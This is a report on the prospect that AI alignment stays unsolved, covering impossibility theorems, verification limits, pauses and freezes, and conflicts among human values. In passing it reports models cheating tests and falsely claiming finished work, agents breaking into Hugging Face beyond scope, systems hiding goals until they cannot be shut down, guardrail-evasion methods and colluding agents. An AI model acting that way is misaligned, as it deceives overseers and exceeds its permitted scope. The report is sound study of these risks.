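# If AI alignment is never solved: permanent restraint and life at a fixed level of AI capability

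## What it would mean for alignment to stay unsolved

The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than the people who oversee them, reliably pursue what people intend. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016 and the worry behind it at least to 1951, when Alan Turing said that thinking machines might outstrip human powers and take control. The problem matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Most plans for building superintelligence assume that somebody will solve the alignment problem along the way. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, objected that nobody had rigorously shown that a solution is possible. If no solution exists, or none is ever found, one option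 is to hold AI permanently at a fixed level of capability.

Coding tests give a simple example of misalignment. Developers sometimes give a model a programming task that has no solution, where the right response is to tell the user so. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites the developers' own figures for such tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished the task.

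An AI can also be misaligned when it understands what people want. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and called the break-in a "misalignment incident". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which described the exploit as "outside intended scope" but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

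The word "alignment" covers several aims, some much closer to success than others. Jha and colleagues separate three: that a system reliably does the task its users set, that it does not worsen social ills such as bias or misinformation, and that it does not pursue goals of its own to the point of taking control from humans. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors makes it more reliable but also more competent, which is unwelcome to anyone who fears a takeover and sees no countermeasures in place. A company could make its chatbots wholly dependable at their daily work without resolving the question of takeover, which is the question that any argument for stopping AI permanently must address.

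### Why greater capability makes the problem harder

For years, the standard way to shape a language model's behavior has been reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn good ratings. The method depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported wide agreement among people working on the method that it would probably fail for superhuman models, because people will not be able to supervise them reliably.

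Better raters would not solve the whole problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system, since that would mean putting it in a position to cause serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings, and then judge how far the results apply to the advanced system. Other sciences often get such judgements wrong and recover. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 forced them to give it up, and the mistake harmed no one. If researchers wrongly judge a superintelligent system to be safe, the mistake may leave nobody able to correct it.

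A system with long-term goals that its makers would not approve of might also conceal them, because it has a reason to behave well for as long as its makers can shut it down or retrain it. Good behaviour under test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once they no longer can. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give this concern, and not all the evidence is discouraging. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats as an open question whether a system capable of resisting correction can be made to accept it, but adds that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models and that some of today's failures may be easier to fix than they look.

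### Unsolved, unsolvable, or solved without confirmation

The problem is unsolved as long as nobody knows a method that justifies enough confidence in building superintelligence, and unsolvable if no such method exists, whether or not anyone can show this. A laboratory might have a technique that works but no way to establish that it works. The problem would still count as unsolved, because solving it requires justified confidence, even though the machine, once built, would do what people wanted. Some theorists take this possibility seriously. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) offers a proof that no general procedure for certifying such systems can be infallible, complete and computationally feasible at once.

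These conditions look much the same to researchers. In each, they have methods that work tolerably on current models, some partial results, and an unresolved argument about whether any of it will hold for stronger systems. Decades of failure would be equally consistent with an unsolvable problem and a solvable one that needs an idea nobody has had. Yampolskiy allows that the problem could be solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable, and writes that nobody knows which with any confidence, although he goes on to argue that full control is impossible. He also quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. Calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky noticed that people use "impossible" to mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that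 "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had only ever used it in the second sense.

Alignment can also appear solved when it isn't. Bowkis and colleagues contrast researchers who know they have found no solution with researchers who believe they have succeeded because nobody has caught the errors in their safety assessment. They regard the undetected errors as a serious danger, because people who know they have failed can still decide not to build.

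What people should do depends on which condition they are in. If the problem is unsolved so far, more time would help, and a halt should come with a large research effort. If it is unsolvable, further research towards a full solution is wasted, and people must choose between building superintelligence at whatever risk remains and never building it. If a working method exists but hasn't been confirmed, the effort should go into verifying it, and a permanent halt would give up benefits that were available all along.

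Whether alignment is logically impossible or only unsolvable in practice may matter less in the near term than it seems. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a LessWrong post by Remmelt, argues that self-sufficient machines would over time remake the environment to suit their own physical needs, whatever values they started with. One commenter replied that this shows at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice. Remmelt answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development now. He is right, but a permanent halt needs a stronger justification, because a problem that one generation cannot solve in practice may be solvable with later tools.

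### What counts as a solution

The definition of "unsolved" contains the phrase "enough confidence", and people disagree widely about how much is enough.

The strictest standard is proof. Yampolskiy holds that where the survival of humanity is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety", so a system that is merely safer than the alternatives is not enough. Several impossibility theorems bear on whether this standard can be met. The Guaranteed Safe AI research programme aims for something close to it by combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann replies that such guarantees are only as good as the world model and the specification, and that an accurate model of an open, changing world is a lot to assume.

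A looser standard allows some probability of catastrophe, provided that it is low and the estimate is trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues describe the goal of an automated alignment programme as a well-calibrated and reassuring estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Großmann objects that rare failures add up. A fault that appears once in a million uses will appear about a hundred times a day in a system with a hundred million daily uses. Most such faults would do little damage, so the objection matters mainly where a single failure can spread or cannot be reversed. A superintelligent system could well produce failures of both kinds.

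The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks that any fixed and very high safety standard can defeat its own purpose. In an essay on restraining AI development, he puts the chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential) from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk entirely, waiting fifty years for a proof of safety would expose humanity to an avoidable risk of nearly 5 per cent. A developer who could already reduce the danger from AI to 1 per cent would therefore increase the total risk by waiting that long to reach zero. Superintelligence might not remove all the other risk, and might bring new dangers of its own, but the example shows that the acceptable level of risk from AI depends partly on the harm that delay would cause.

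Carlsmith favours case-by-case approval, in which developers would have to justify each new level of capability before moving to it. The restrictions would stay in force afterwards, and no one would assume that the problem gets solved "once and for all". Großmann, who is far more sceptical about alignment, also treats safety as continuing work. He argues that human values differ and change, and that AI systems themselves help to change them, so developers cannot align a system to a stable set of values and consider the work finished.

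Apart from how sure people must be, there is the matter of how much a solution has to achieve. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets the bar fairly low. In his sense people have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent agents, avoided losing control of them, and become able to draw safely on their main beneficial abilities. He lists several more exacting demands that he does not make:

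- safety at all scales, so that people could go on safely to the most powerful systems physically possible;
- fully competitive safety, which adds that careful developers can keep pace with extremely reckless ones;
- permanent safety, under which loss of control never happens at any later time;
- complete alignment, in which the system fully shares the values that people would hold after ideal reflection.

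Whether humanity might never solve alignment depends on what counts as a solution, so two people can agree on every technical fact and still disagree sharply about whether it is solvable. If a solution means proof that the most powerful possible systems will stay safe forever in an open world, probably nobody will find one. If it means an acceptably low risk from the first, least powerful superintelligence, the question is open, and neither past failures nor worst-case theorems settle it. Under case-by-case approval, perhaps nobody will ever declare the problem solved. Approvals could stop because no developer can make an adequate case for the next increase in capability, and the last approved level would then become the limit in practice.

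### Solving the problem or avoiding it

Carlsmith wants to prevent a "loss of control", in which AI systems gain so much power, through behaviour that neither their users nor their designers intended, that humans end up sidelined or dead. Many systems with different aims could bring this about piecemeal, without a coordinated revolt. People can prevent it without solving the alignment problem. In his terms, they *avoid* the problem if they do not build superintelligent agents, and they *handle* it if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited tasks or in very restrictive settings.

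People might avoid the alignment problem and still get some or most of the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith mentions narrower AI systems, systems without long-term goals and enhanced human thinking as other ways to do this. He calls the outcome "victory" if people stay safe and get the main benefits, and "costly non-failure" if they stay safe but lose those benefits.

His idea of solving alignment includes building the systems. But a civilisation could learn how to build superintelligence safely and then decide not to. Whether it knows how to build superintelligence safely and whether it does so are therefore separate questions, which gives four combinations.

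| | Someone builds superintelligence | Nobody builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment solved** | People can use its main abilities safely: "solving" in Carlsmith's sense | People know how to build it safely and hold back, for now or for good |
| **Alignment unsolved** | A gamble, which may end in loss of control, in good luck, or in "handling" through tightly limited use | "Avoiding": the world's present position, and a permanent freeze if it never ends |

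From here on, this report considers the case at the lower right, where alignment stays unsolved and humanity responds by never building superintelligence. The table also helps distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that alignment is unsolved, that it is unsolvable, and that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Someone can accept the third and reject the first two, for instance out of concern for the machines. Carlsmith worries that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and that techniques for controlling them could then be seriously unjust. Someone can also think alignment is unsolvable and still favour building superintelligence, if the remaining risk seems worth taking.

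Carlsmith supports restraint but does not think it should be permanent. He sees a global pause as a temporary stage in which people can work towards a fuller solution. Permanent restraint would need lasting, intrusive enforcement, which he expects to be hard to sustain and possibly dangerous in itself. Losing the main benefits of superintelligence for ever could also be catastrophic. He guesses that a decision never to build it would be "a serious mistake". These concerns about harm and feasibility do not show that alignment can be solved, so someone who doubts that it can still has to weigh them against the risk of building superintelligence without a solution.

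### Pauses, freezes and plateaus

In a pause, development of more capable AI stops, but the pause's supporters intend it to resume on a set date or when some condition is met. An indefinite pause has no set end and might last forever. A permanent freeze is a halt that never ends, so AI capability stays at or below a fixed level, called the capability ceiling. The first two terms describe what people have decided, whereas "permanent freeze" describes what actually happens.

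A pause can therefore become a permanent freeze without any further decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", a phrase Großmann quotes to criticise the idea of a one-time solution. If the problem can never be solved and the halt endures, the pause is a permanent freeze, although those who agreed to it may not have wanted one. Even after forty years without a solution, people would not know whether one was two years away or impossible. The standard they chose at the start would matter a lot, since a halt that lifts only on proof is far more likely to last than one that lifts when the estimated risk falls below an agreed figure.

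AI could also stop improving without anybody choosing it. Developers might run short of affordable chips, electricity or useful data, or the known methods might stop yielding gains. Daily life on such a plateau could look much like life under a freeze, with the same limit on what AI can contribute to medicine or research. The politics would be quite different, because nobody could build more capable systems. A plateau would require no treaty or inspectors, but it would also give nobody a reason to prepare for the day when somebody could build them. A single discovery might end the plateau while alignment was still unsolved and no institution was ready to stop people from using that discovery.

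## Mathematical arguments that alignment cannot be guaranteed

Several researchers argue that a mathematical proof of safety, the strictest standard for a solution to the alignment problem, is impossible. They rely on theorems about the limits of logic and computation, most of them more than fifty years old. Nobody seriously disputes the theorems, but people disagree about how much they imply about AI systems that might be built. If these researchers are right, a halt that could end only with such a proof would be permanent.

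### The halting argument

In 1936 Alan Turing asked whether one procedure could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, looping for ever if the procedure predicts it will finish and stopping if the procedure predicts it will loop. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case after finitely many steps.

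*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends the result from whether a program halts to whether it causes harm. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

1. Suppose a procedure called *Harm* can tell whether any given program, running on any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any computation at all. Write a new program that first runs this computation in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and then, if the computation finishes, carries out a harmful act.
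3. The new program harms people if the computation finishes. If the computation runs for ever, the program never reaches the harmful act.
4. Apply *Harm* to the new program. The answer also settles whether the computation finishes.
5. Since this works for every computation, *Harm* would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so *Harm* cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can carry out any computation, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy for containing such a machine.

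In the halting argument, a control strategy contains a machine only if it stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run in every other case. The argument does not rule out a more cautious strategy that refuses to run anything that has not been shown to be harmless. Such a strategy would let no harmful program through, but it would also block a great many harmless ones.

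The paper's own illustration also cuts both ways. A "busy beaver" is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 about forty programs with only five internal states still defeated analysis, so Alfonseca and colleagues inferred that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled every five-state case with a machine-checked proof. The general problem is as undecidable as ever, but people solved those cases with enough work. (They had decades, and the programs were tiny.)

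### Rice's theorem and the sorting program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result to any yes-or-no question about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. He proved that no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Questions about behaviour include whether a program will ever print the letter X or act outside a permitted set. Whether it contains more than a hundred instructions is a question about its code, and can be answered by counting. Rice's theorem applies to alignment because alignment concerns behaviour, and some programs are aligned while others are not.

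The same result applies to sorting, so no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and decide whether it sorts lists correctly. Programmers nonetheless write sorting programs and prove them correct. One simple method takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already sorted. An empty list is in order, and inserting an item in the right place keeps an ordered list in order, so the list is still in order after the last insertion. This argument covers infinitely many lists, though nobody has tested more than a few of them. The programmer only had to write one program in a way that allowed it to be proved correct, which doesn't require a procedure for judging arbitrary programs.

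So Rice's theorem doesn't rule out building a particular AI and proving it safe. The sorting example makes this look easier than it is, however, because the specification is so short. The output must be in order and contain exactly the items that went in. Even here it is easy to leave something out. If the only condition were that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Nobody has a comparable specification for "does no serious harm", and some philosophers doubt that human values provide a fixed target at all.

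The sorting example does not refute one version of the argument. A superintelligence might be a single fixed program that can run any computation its input describes. In that case, no algorithm can determine for every possible input whether the program will do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligence of this kind. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) goes further and argues from Turing and Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably.

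That goes too far, because a system can be unpredictable in some respects and perfectly reliable in others. A web browser runs whatever code a page sends it, and no procedure can decide in general whether that code will finish. The browser's designers can still block the code from reaching the user's files, and if they build the barrier properly, it holds whatever the code computes. In the terms of the halting argument, they have removed the harmful operation. This is harder to do with a superintelligence that advises people, because its only operation might be to send text, and a message to a particular person could be enough to cause harm. Which channels can do harm is a hard practical question that computability theory does little to answer.

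### Finite machines and the cost of checking

Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory, so they can only be in finitely many states. A computer that returns to an earlier state without new input will repeat itself forever, so in principle one can decide whether it halts by watching it for long enough. This is impossible in practice because even a million bits of memory, a tiny amount by current standards, allow 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, while the observable universe contains fewer than 2 to the power of 266 atoms. The question for real machines is therefore whether there is a shortcut that avoids checking every state.

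There is probably no fast method that can verify every neural network. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in a peer-reviewed conference paper in 2017 that verifying simple properties of a common type of network, built from units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, is NP-complete. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Here the answer is an input that makes the network misbehave, which anyone can confirm by running the network. The reverse question, whether the network behaves well on *every* input, belongs to a class called coNP, where a counterexample is quick to check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete even for networks only four units wide. Großmann cites a stronger result by Bergsträßer, Cotterell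 and Lin, who studied an idealised kind of transformer, the design behind language models, and found that verifying even simple properties takes an exponential amount of memory in the worst case.

Two single-author preprints apply such results to alignment. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that checking whether an AI's policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and builds a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on inputs that make it false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true under every assignment, and checking this is a standard coNP-complete problem. The proof assumes that the system is flexible enough to encode any such formula, a reasonable assumption for large networks.

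Even aircraft are not required to be perfectly safe, so Yao extends the result to systems that are allowed a small error rate. The extension covers only error rates below 2 to the power of −*m*, the rate produced by one bad input among all possible inputs. With thirty variables, that limit is slightly under one in a billion, and it halves with each additional variable. Yao suggests that society would tolerate at most one failure in a billion, and claims that this rate falls "squarely" in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem implies nearly the opposite, because the error rates it covers shrink as the system becomes more complex.

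Another of Yao's claims, that safe policies occupy zero volume in the space of possible networks, rests on a faulty proof. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin varies continuously with its parameters. But under that assumption, a network with some margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change to its parameters, so the safe networks around it occupy a volume greater than zero.

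Yao answers the objection that worst cases are rare by arguing that capable systems are optimisers, and that an optimiser with bad aims will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst *inputs* to a given system, but complexity theory concerns the worst *systems* a verifier might have to examine, such as a policy designed to encode a difficult formula. A developer who wants to pass inspection can avoid building one of those. Whether ordinary training produces networks that are hard to verify is a separate, empirical question. Großmann, who cites Yao's theorem with approval, grants that it doesn't make every restricted system hard to verify, but adds that worst-case analysis is still the right tool when people ask for general guarantees.

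### Testing, proof and probability

The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines the hardness results with an argument about evidence. An ideal verifier would never certify a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties, but not all three when the system must behave well over an unlimited range of inputs. For systems that can run any computation, the argument relies on Rice's theorem. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because they work with limited text and numerical precision. For them, the relevant obstacle is NP-hardness.

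A toy example illustrates the argument about evidence. A system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "1" if the number exceeds a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A system with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with threshold 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so someone who tests only other inputs cannot tell them apart. Agarwal observes that however many tests a verifier runs, some gap remains in which an aligned and a misaligned system could differ.

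This argument holds for testing but not for verification in general, because it assumes that the verifier can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A verifier who can read the program will find the number 0.04 or 0.06 written in it. Agarwal opens with a sorting program as the model of a true guarantee, and a proof about sorting covers infinitely many inputs without a single test. For large networks, it is nearly realistic to assume that verifiers can only test, since nobody can yet read the parameters in this way, but better methods of interpreting networks could change that.

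Agarwal also calculates how much a verifier must miss. In the toy example, a verifier that runs *n* tests and never certifies a bad system can be forced to reject good systems over a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. That is 5 per cent of the whole range with nine tests and about 0.00005 per cent with a million. The problem is much worse for large networks, because the number of separate regions in which their behaviour can differ grows very rapidly with size.

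In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output above a safe level throughout a square region of inputs, then applied a fast, cautious verification method. The method certified up to 49 per cent of the region and gave no result for the larger areas tried. It never gave a false certificate. Slower, exact methods can handle networks of that size, so the experiment mostly measures the weakness of one tool. It does show the effect of giving up completeness, which is that the verifier fails to certify some systems that may be safe. This is a drawback, but not a catastrophic one.

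Even when it is hard to verify that a system never fails, it may be fairly easy to bound the probability that it fails. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a system fails less than once in a billion uses. About three billion randomly chosen trials without a failure would support that conclusion with 95 per cent confidence, and the number of trials doesn't depend on how complicated the system is. Yao's hardness theorem doesn't rule this out, because the developer isn't asking whether the failure rate is exactly zero.

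A failure rate of one in a billion may still be too high. Yao calculates that a system making a thousand decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days at that rate. The trials must also resemble the situations the system will meet in use, and no amount of testing can ensure this if the system behaves better when tested. Both difficulties are serious, and they would remain even if someone found a fast method for solving every NP-complete problem.

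### Gödel's theorem and unprovable truths

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, applies this result to AI. Any formal system adequate for reasoning about a general AI must include arithmetic, so in some cases an AI will be safe but the system will be unable to prove it. This is true, but tolerable, because developers need only one design that they can prove safe and can discard any that they can't.

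*Robust AI Security and Alignment: A Sisyphean Endeavor?* (Vassilev, 2025), a single-author manuscript from the US standards agency NIST, applies a later form of Gödel's theorem, due to Gregory Chaitin, to the guardrails that companies put around chatbots to block forbidden requests. The argument concerns statements of the form "no program of length *n* or less can output this prompt". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, so the statement is true for some prompts. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, then prints the prompt in question. This program needs to contain little more than the number *n*, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n*. If the search succeeded, the program would output a prompt that no program of length *n* or less can output. This is a contradiction,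 so the search can never succeed, and no checker can verify any of these statements for large *n*.

Vassilev's proof does not support its conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without computing that length. The search in the proof also runs through the forbidden prompts one by one, so it assumes they can be listed. The conclusion also cannot hold for every policy, because a policy that blocked every prompt would be useless but would let nothing through. Guardrails do fail constantly, and Vassilev describes many of the methods used to defeat them, from role play to requests hidden in pictures made of text characters. That evidence is far more persuasive than the theorem. Vassilev's advice that defenders keep searching for new attacks and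 updating the rules is sensible whether or not the argument from Gödel holds.

### Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis

Yampolskiy makes the broadest claim in this literature, that humans cannot keep full control of a superintelligence by any means. He reasons that superintelligence is uncontrollable if every method of control fails, and over several years he has argued separately that people will be unable to verify advanced AI, to monitor it and to control it. In 2023, he and Mario Brcic published a survey of impossibility results in the peer-reviewed journal *ACM Computing Surveys*.

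The individual results are too weak to support that conclusion. Many of them apply only to arbitrary systems or rule out only certainty, so they leave open a system designed to be checkable or a guarantee that is very likely to hold. Adding more results with the same gap does not close it. Yampolskiy's notion of unverifiability, which Gumbau Mezquita traces to a 2017 paper, covers mathematical proofs and ordinary software as well as intelligent agents, on the grounds that nobody can verify any of them completely. By that standard, mathematicians have never verified a long proof, yet people have good reason to rely on long proofs.

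Yampolskiy answers that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake, so the level of confidence accepted in mathematics might be too low here. This is a strong argument for caution, but it is about acceptable risk, so anyone who finds it convincing should oppose building superintelligence even if the impossibility theorems had never been proved.

### Building systems that can be checked

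The most direct reply to the theorems comes from Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*. They accept all the theorems and agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose that developers instead build AIs only from a finite set of components with proven properties, combined by operations that preserve those properties. Every system built this way has those properties too, and developers can build an unlimited number of different systems.

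Their simplest design filters outputs with a "judge", a program that determines whether a proposed output is acceptable for a given input. The design assumes that somebody has already written this program. The judge checks every output before it leaves the system, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. The combined system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject, whatever the network inside it has learned. The filter takes extra computing time and makes the system somewhat less useful whenever the default replaces a real answer.

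The filter works only if the network finishes and produces an output. A basic network always does, because it performs a fixed number of steps. An AI agent may not, because it runs a model repeatedly in a loop, which can reintroduce the halting problem. Melo and colleagues therefore require every system to halt. A counter can stop the system after a set number of steps, or its objective can include a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward. They compare this to mortality in living things.

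Halting makes a system's alignment decidable but, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, does not make the system aligned. Decidable means that a checker could settle the matter given enough time, but the time needed may still be infeasible. They want designs small enough to check, with perhaps thirty final states for human specialists to examine one by one. They also assume that the judge exists. The judge is trivial for a classifier that must output a number between 0 and 1. For an agent that negotiates contracts or designs proteins, the judge would have to predict each action's effects, including those that continue after the agent has halted. A program that could do this would itself contain most of a solution to the alignment problem.

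The time limit reduces the approach's generality only slightly, since most useful tasks have a deadline anyway and people can approve a further run when one ends. The requirement to build only from proven parts reduces it much more, because it excludes the large trained networks behind almost all recent progress. Alfonseca and colleagues had made this objection years earlier, arguing that formal verification suits narrow systems such as train scheduling, whereas people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which involve the whole state of the world.

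Current work on certificates for language models supports these arguments so far. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) attaches machine-checkable proofs to particular properties of a model's work, such as how sensitive its internal representation of a text is to small edits. That certificate is never wrong when it applies. However, the condition it depends on held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 per cent of short queries written to cause trouble, so even this narrow guarantee was mostly unavailable against an adversary.

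### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita has a further objection to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can in principle be checked. But a general AI may rewrite itself, and the guarantee then has to cover whatever finite system it becomes next. He uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that no procedure can provide such a guarantee.

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide which statements in this language are true in every finite structure, meaning every finite collection of objects, however arranged. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete record of the program running and stopping. Some finite structure fits this description only if the program stops, because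 a run that never ends has no complete finite record. A procedure that could decide what is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out a stronger guarantee than anyone needs. "Every finite structure" includes computers larger than the universe. Once engineers set a maximum size, only finitely many configurations remain and the question becomes decidable, although checking them may still take impossibly long. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no procedure can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. This applies Rice's theorem to modifications, and it too rules out a stronger guarantee than engineers need. They can avoid having to predict the effects of arbitrary modifications by allowing only those that come with a proof of safety, since checking a finished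 proof is routine even when finding one is hard.

Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying modification among the available safeguards but calls it a sacrifice, because a system restricted in this way cannot adopt every improvement it discovers. He is right, and a self-improving AI under such a rule would probably fall behind one without it. He also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep an automatic certificate. This holds for arbitrary changes, but nobody knows how much a system could improve through provably safe changes alone, because no capable AI has been built to work this way.

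It still follows from these arguments that no laboratory or regulator will ever have a universal test that always reports correctly whether an advanced system is safe, however it was built. A halt that could end only once such a test existed would therefore be permanent. Anyone who wants an advanced system approved will have to supply evidence for that particular system, either a proof that others can check or a bound on the risk that others have reason to trust. Developers of today's largest models cannot offer such a proof of alignment, because they did not design those models to be provable.

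## How alignment could stay unsolved without being impossible

The theorems don't rule out building a particular advanced system safely and showing that it is safe, but this may still never happen, for more ordinary reasons. People may never settle what such a system should aim at, or never have a test that convinces them it is safe. Research may also slow down while the risk is still too high to accept.

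### No settled target

Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment lacks a well-defined target. He objects first to judging alignment by results. An AI that invented the transformer in 2000 would have done what people at the time wanted. If transformers later caused severe social harm, anyone judging by results would have to call that AI misaligned. The term would then cover every bad outcome without explaining any of them, so Großmann wants people to define the target beforehand, much as negligence law judges an act by what the person could have known at the time.

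Fixing it beforehand is hard. People disagree about values, and one person's values often conflict with each other. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people want. The facts can also change. In another of Großmann's examples, a drug company asks an AI to improve how a protein binds, which is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding. Even removing bias from language models involves contested choices. One early method required somebody to decide which associations were stereotypes, and it deleted the one between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

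AI systems can also change the values by which people judge them, an effect Großmann calls performative target shift. If years of working with AI agents make people more willing to let machines make decisions, behaviour that once looked like overreach will start to count as aligned, even though the machines have not changed. A permanent freeze would not prevent this, because people would still use the systems below the capability ceiling every day.

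Eckersley (2019) expressed the conflict between values mathematically in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Großmann describes this as a result from social choice, the theory of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the best known in that field, shows that no voting method can turn everyone's rankings into a satisfactory ranking for society. Eckersley thought that Arrow's theorem might not apply to AI, because it depends on constraints that an AI's designers may escape, such as a ban on comparing how strongly different people want things. He relied instead on theorems, mostly by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist.

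Made-up numbers can illustrate the simplest one, on a scale where 100 is a superb life and a score just above 0 is a life barely worth living.

1. Start with a billion people at 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add a vastly larger group of people at 1. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living, so the outcome is no worse.
3. Replace this with an equal population of the same size, everyone at 2. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good, because it removes a huge inequality and nearly everyone is better off.
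4. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is plainly better.

The crowd at 3 must then be better than the billion at 100. But most people also believe that some population of superb lives, say that first billion, is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. No complete ranking of outcomes is consistent with all of these judgements.

Eckersley argued that having the AI learn its objective from human feedback doesn't help if it still learns a complete ranking of outcomes. He proposed letting the system answer "cannot compare" for some pairs. He proved that when comparisons form a cycle, at least two must stay open, because a single open one would be settled by the rest. A system facing an open comparison could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, though Eckersley thought none of these ideal. They still seem tolerable, since the theorem applies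 equally to a health service that allocates money by years of life saved, and health services function. The theorem rules out an AI that both maximises one complete objective and satisfies everybody's intuitions, which is a reason not to build that kind of AI.

Großmann's third claim is that AI systems may behave badly together even if each meets an agreed target. He cites Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with organisations of agents, using models whose developer had trained them to follow the written constitution of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal and found that private messages could lead them to pursue conflicting aims without being told to collude. Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that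 none showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies are evidence that present safety training can fail when agents work in groups, which is a weaker claim than his.

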